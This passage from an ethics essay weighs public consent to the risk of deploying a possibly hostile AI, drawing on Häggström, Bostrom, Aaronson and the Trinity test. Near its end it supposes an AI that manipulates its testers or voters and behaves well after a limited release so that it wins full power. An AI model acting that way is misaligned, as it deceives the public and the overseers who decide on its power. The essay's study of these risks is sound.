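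A national election would fall far short of that. American voters could authorise an American company, but the United States has only about 4 per cent of the world's people. No institution exists that could hold a worldwide vote. If organising one took two months, the epidemic would kill 6 million people at 100,000 a day. Opinion polls would be quicker. Häggström cites some as suggesting that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. But people might answer differently if slowing down meant 20 million deaths. The AI could also influence the result, since persuasion is one of the dangerous abilities developers test for.

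A majority can also agree to a risk that falls mainly on other people. If a hostile AI would kill only the inhabitants of one small country, the rest of the world could outvote them. People usually accept losing an election partly because they may win the next one. Anyone the AI kills loses that chance, so a majority has less authority to impose this risk than to set taxes.

The seven might instead appeal to hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give if asked. Doctors rely on something like this when they treat an unconscious patient. It is reasonable when asking is impossible and almost everyone would say yes. But if a conscious patient refuses surgery, the surgeon may not operate just because a more rational patient would have agreed. If the seven have time to consult people, they can't replace the answers with their own guess.

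Young children and people not yet born cannot say whether they accept the risk. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, describes the debate about future generations' consent to genetic engineering as "mired in philosophical confusion". For both groups, it may be clearer to ask whether a decision is good for them.

### What each person stands to lose

Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects, which in the epidemic case could vary a good deal with age. Suppose 800 million people, a tenth of the population, are over 65 and suffer three quarters of the deaths from the epidemic. A hostile AI would kill people of all ages alike. Under limited use, a hostile AI would let the epidemic run its course and kill another 10 million people. The table gives each person's chance of dying if there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI is hostile.

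| Option | Over 65 | 65 or younger |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1.88% | 0.07% |
| Limited use | 0.81% | 0.04% |
| Hand over full power | 0.71% | 0.63% |

If the only choice were between refusing and handing over full power, the older group would want the AI and the younger group would not. A majority vote would lead to refusal. A contractualist who compared individual prospects would hand over power, because refusing raises an older person's risk of death by about 1.2 percentage points, while handing over raises a younger person's by about 0.6. But the expected death toll is 51 million if power is handed over and 20 million if it is refused. Majority consent and justification to each person can therefore conflict, and neither can safely replace a comparison of expected deaths.

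Limited use removes most of the conflict. With these figures, it gives both groups better prospects than refusal until the chance of hostility reaches 25 per cent. Older people would do slightly better with full power, but they lose only 0.1 points by accepting limited use, whereas younger people would lose about 0.6 points under full power.

If a limited AI turned out to be hostile, 10 million people who would have survived a refusal would die, and they would have a serious complaint. The seven could at least say that the decision had improved everyone's chances when they made it, which they could not say to younger people after handing over full power. Choosing a limited AI is the closest the group can come to unanimous consent, though some people would still object because they think hostility is more likely or distrust the seven.

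### The Faust parameter

Consent to a risk also depends on its size. Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe she would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 per cent. Häggström describes the parameter more broadly, as the extinction risk below which a person would not want to halt AI development. The two versions could have quite different values, because someone might accept a larger risk to escape other dangers than to satisfy her curiosity.

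A 2 per cent chance of killing everyone means 160 million expected deaths. Häggström finds even a one-in-a-million chance troubling, since it means 8,000 expected deaths for one product. He doesn't treat that calculation as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous harms. He declines to name his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

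The Faust parameter measures how much risk one person would accept, not how much she may impose on others. Setting the limit at the most cautious person's figure gives everyone a veto, while setting it at the median may expose half the population to more risk than they would accept.

Häggström also warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. If every release has an independent 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance that at least one of *n* releases causes it is

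1 − 0.98^*n*.

If each release carries an independent 2 per cent risk of disaster, the cumulative risk is about 18 per cent after 10 releases and 50.7 per cent after 35. Five companies that each released seven models would together create that 50.7 per cent risk, although none of them exceeded 2 per cent on a single release. To keep the total for 35 releases at 2 per cent, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent.

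The calculation depends heavily on the risks being independent. If the 2 per cent reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether a certain training method ever produces a hostile AI, then a method that is safe for one model is safe for all, and the total risk stays near 2 per cent. But newer models have new abilities, so a good record with earlier ones doesn't prove the next one is safe. People who agree to one release have not agreed to the whole series, so the seven should tell the public whether they plan to install one AI or many.

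### Who gains from haste

Even people who agreed about the size of the risk would have different reasons for taking it. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or badly off have more to gain from an early launch of superintelligence than people who are young and secure. Suppose, for illustration, that launching now has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that ten years of research would reduce it to 17 per cent. For an 85-year-old with a 25 per cent chance of surviving those ten years, waiting lowers the chance of living to see a successful launch from 50 to 21 per cent. For a 20-year-old with a 99 per cent chance of surviving them, waiting raises it from 50 to 82 per cent.

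No single level of risk suits both the young and the old. A government could give extra weight to the worst off, which Bostrom thinks would generally favour an earlier launch. He rejects the objection that the young have more at stake because years beyond about 70 add little to a life. His reasons include a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

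But the seven can't infer consent from anyone's age or income. An old person may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and someone with a hard life may have little to lose by Bostrom's measure and still object to strangers gambling with that life. Bostrom also leaves aside most questions about who would benefit, except those that depend on timing. He mentions that people who take part in a successful launch might get disproportionate profits and glory. They would run the same risk of extinction as a farmer who might wait years for the new medicines, but they might gain more, so their willingness to take the risk is poor evidence of his.

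### The Trinity test

In July 1945, American physicists exploded the first atomic bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico. Some of them had earlier worried that such a bomb might destroy all life on Earth. *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that Edward Teller raised the possibility at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. A fission bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei fused, releasing enough energy to fuse more of them until the whole atmosphere burned. Few people heard about this danger. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists eight physicists at the meeting besides Robert Oppenheimer, who summarised its discussions that August.

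Oppenheimer took the train to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, another leader of the bomb project, that the bomb might destroy the world. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the visit to July 1943, but it also places Hiroshima three years after this period, so 1942 seems likelier. The two men also feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Compton later said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He and Oppenheimer decided to continue the project while trying to measure the danger.

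Accounts differ on how much risk of igniting the atmosphere the physicists would have accepted. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had set a limit of three chances in a million. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, that limit meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. But a Nautilus article questions how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of the interview's quotations closely match Compton's memoir. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, denied that the physicists had ever worked with a probability. He had quickly found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, and he later called ignition "simply impossible".

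Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained in a report that the fire could spread only if fusion heated the surrounding air faster than the air lost energy by radiation. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen would react, and still found that radiation losses "always overcompensate the gains" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). Yet they ended the report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

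The report dates from 1946, a year after the Trinity test, so its inconclusive last sentence isn't evidence that anyone ignored a written warning, although Häggström presents the test as going ahead despite it. The report also covered hydrogen bombs far more powerful than the bomb tested at Trinity, and some of the remaining doubt may have concerned those. Häggström has better support for the claim that the people in charge did not know for certain that the atmosphere was safe.

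Even an excellent calculation can contain an undiscovered error. Suppose there was a one in a thousand chance that the physicists had made a serious mistake, and a one in a hundred chance that the bomb would ignite the air if they had. The overall risk would then have been one in 100,000, over three times the limit Buck reported, no matter how small a risk they had calculated.

Nobody asked the public for consent. Asking would have revealed the bomb project to Germany, which was a strong excuse for secrecy in 1942 but a much weaker one by July 1945, when Germany had surrendered, though the war with Japan continued. Most people learned of the danger only from Buck's article, and the report stayed classified until 1973. If Bethe was right, the physicists exposed nobody to a real risk of burning the atmosphere. But people outside the project had no way to check this, and the physicists were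 judging the safety of their own work.

### How an AI differs from the atmosphere

Häggström sees a resemblance between the 1946 report and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources without human help, and released it despite saying that the risks needed further research.

Nitrogen nuclei react the same way whoever is testing them, so physicists could assume the worst about the reaction and calculate a limit that held everywhere. No known laws allow a similar calculation for an AI, and Häggström argues that no finite number of tests can cover every situation the AI might meet.

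Unlike a bomb, an AI may also deceive its testers. Häggström points out that testing can itself be dangerous, because an AI that is very good at manipulating people might manipulate the testers. The Trinity explosion showed that a bomb of that kind would not ignite the atmosphere, but one safe release of an AI is much weaker evidence that a more capable successor would be safe.

People can give an AI power gradually, whereas the physicists could not set off a small part of an atomic explosion to see whether the air caught fire. The seven could first ask people to accept limited use, then publish what happened and seek a separate decision before handing over more power. Each request would be easier to understand than a single vote on full power. But a hostile AI that wanted the second vote to succeed would behave well after the first, and the public would have to know that when it voted.
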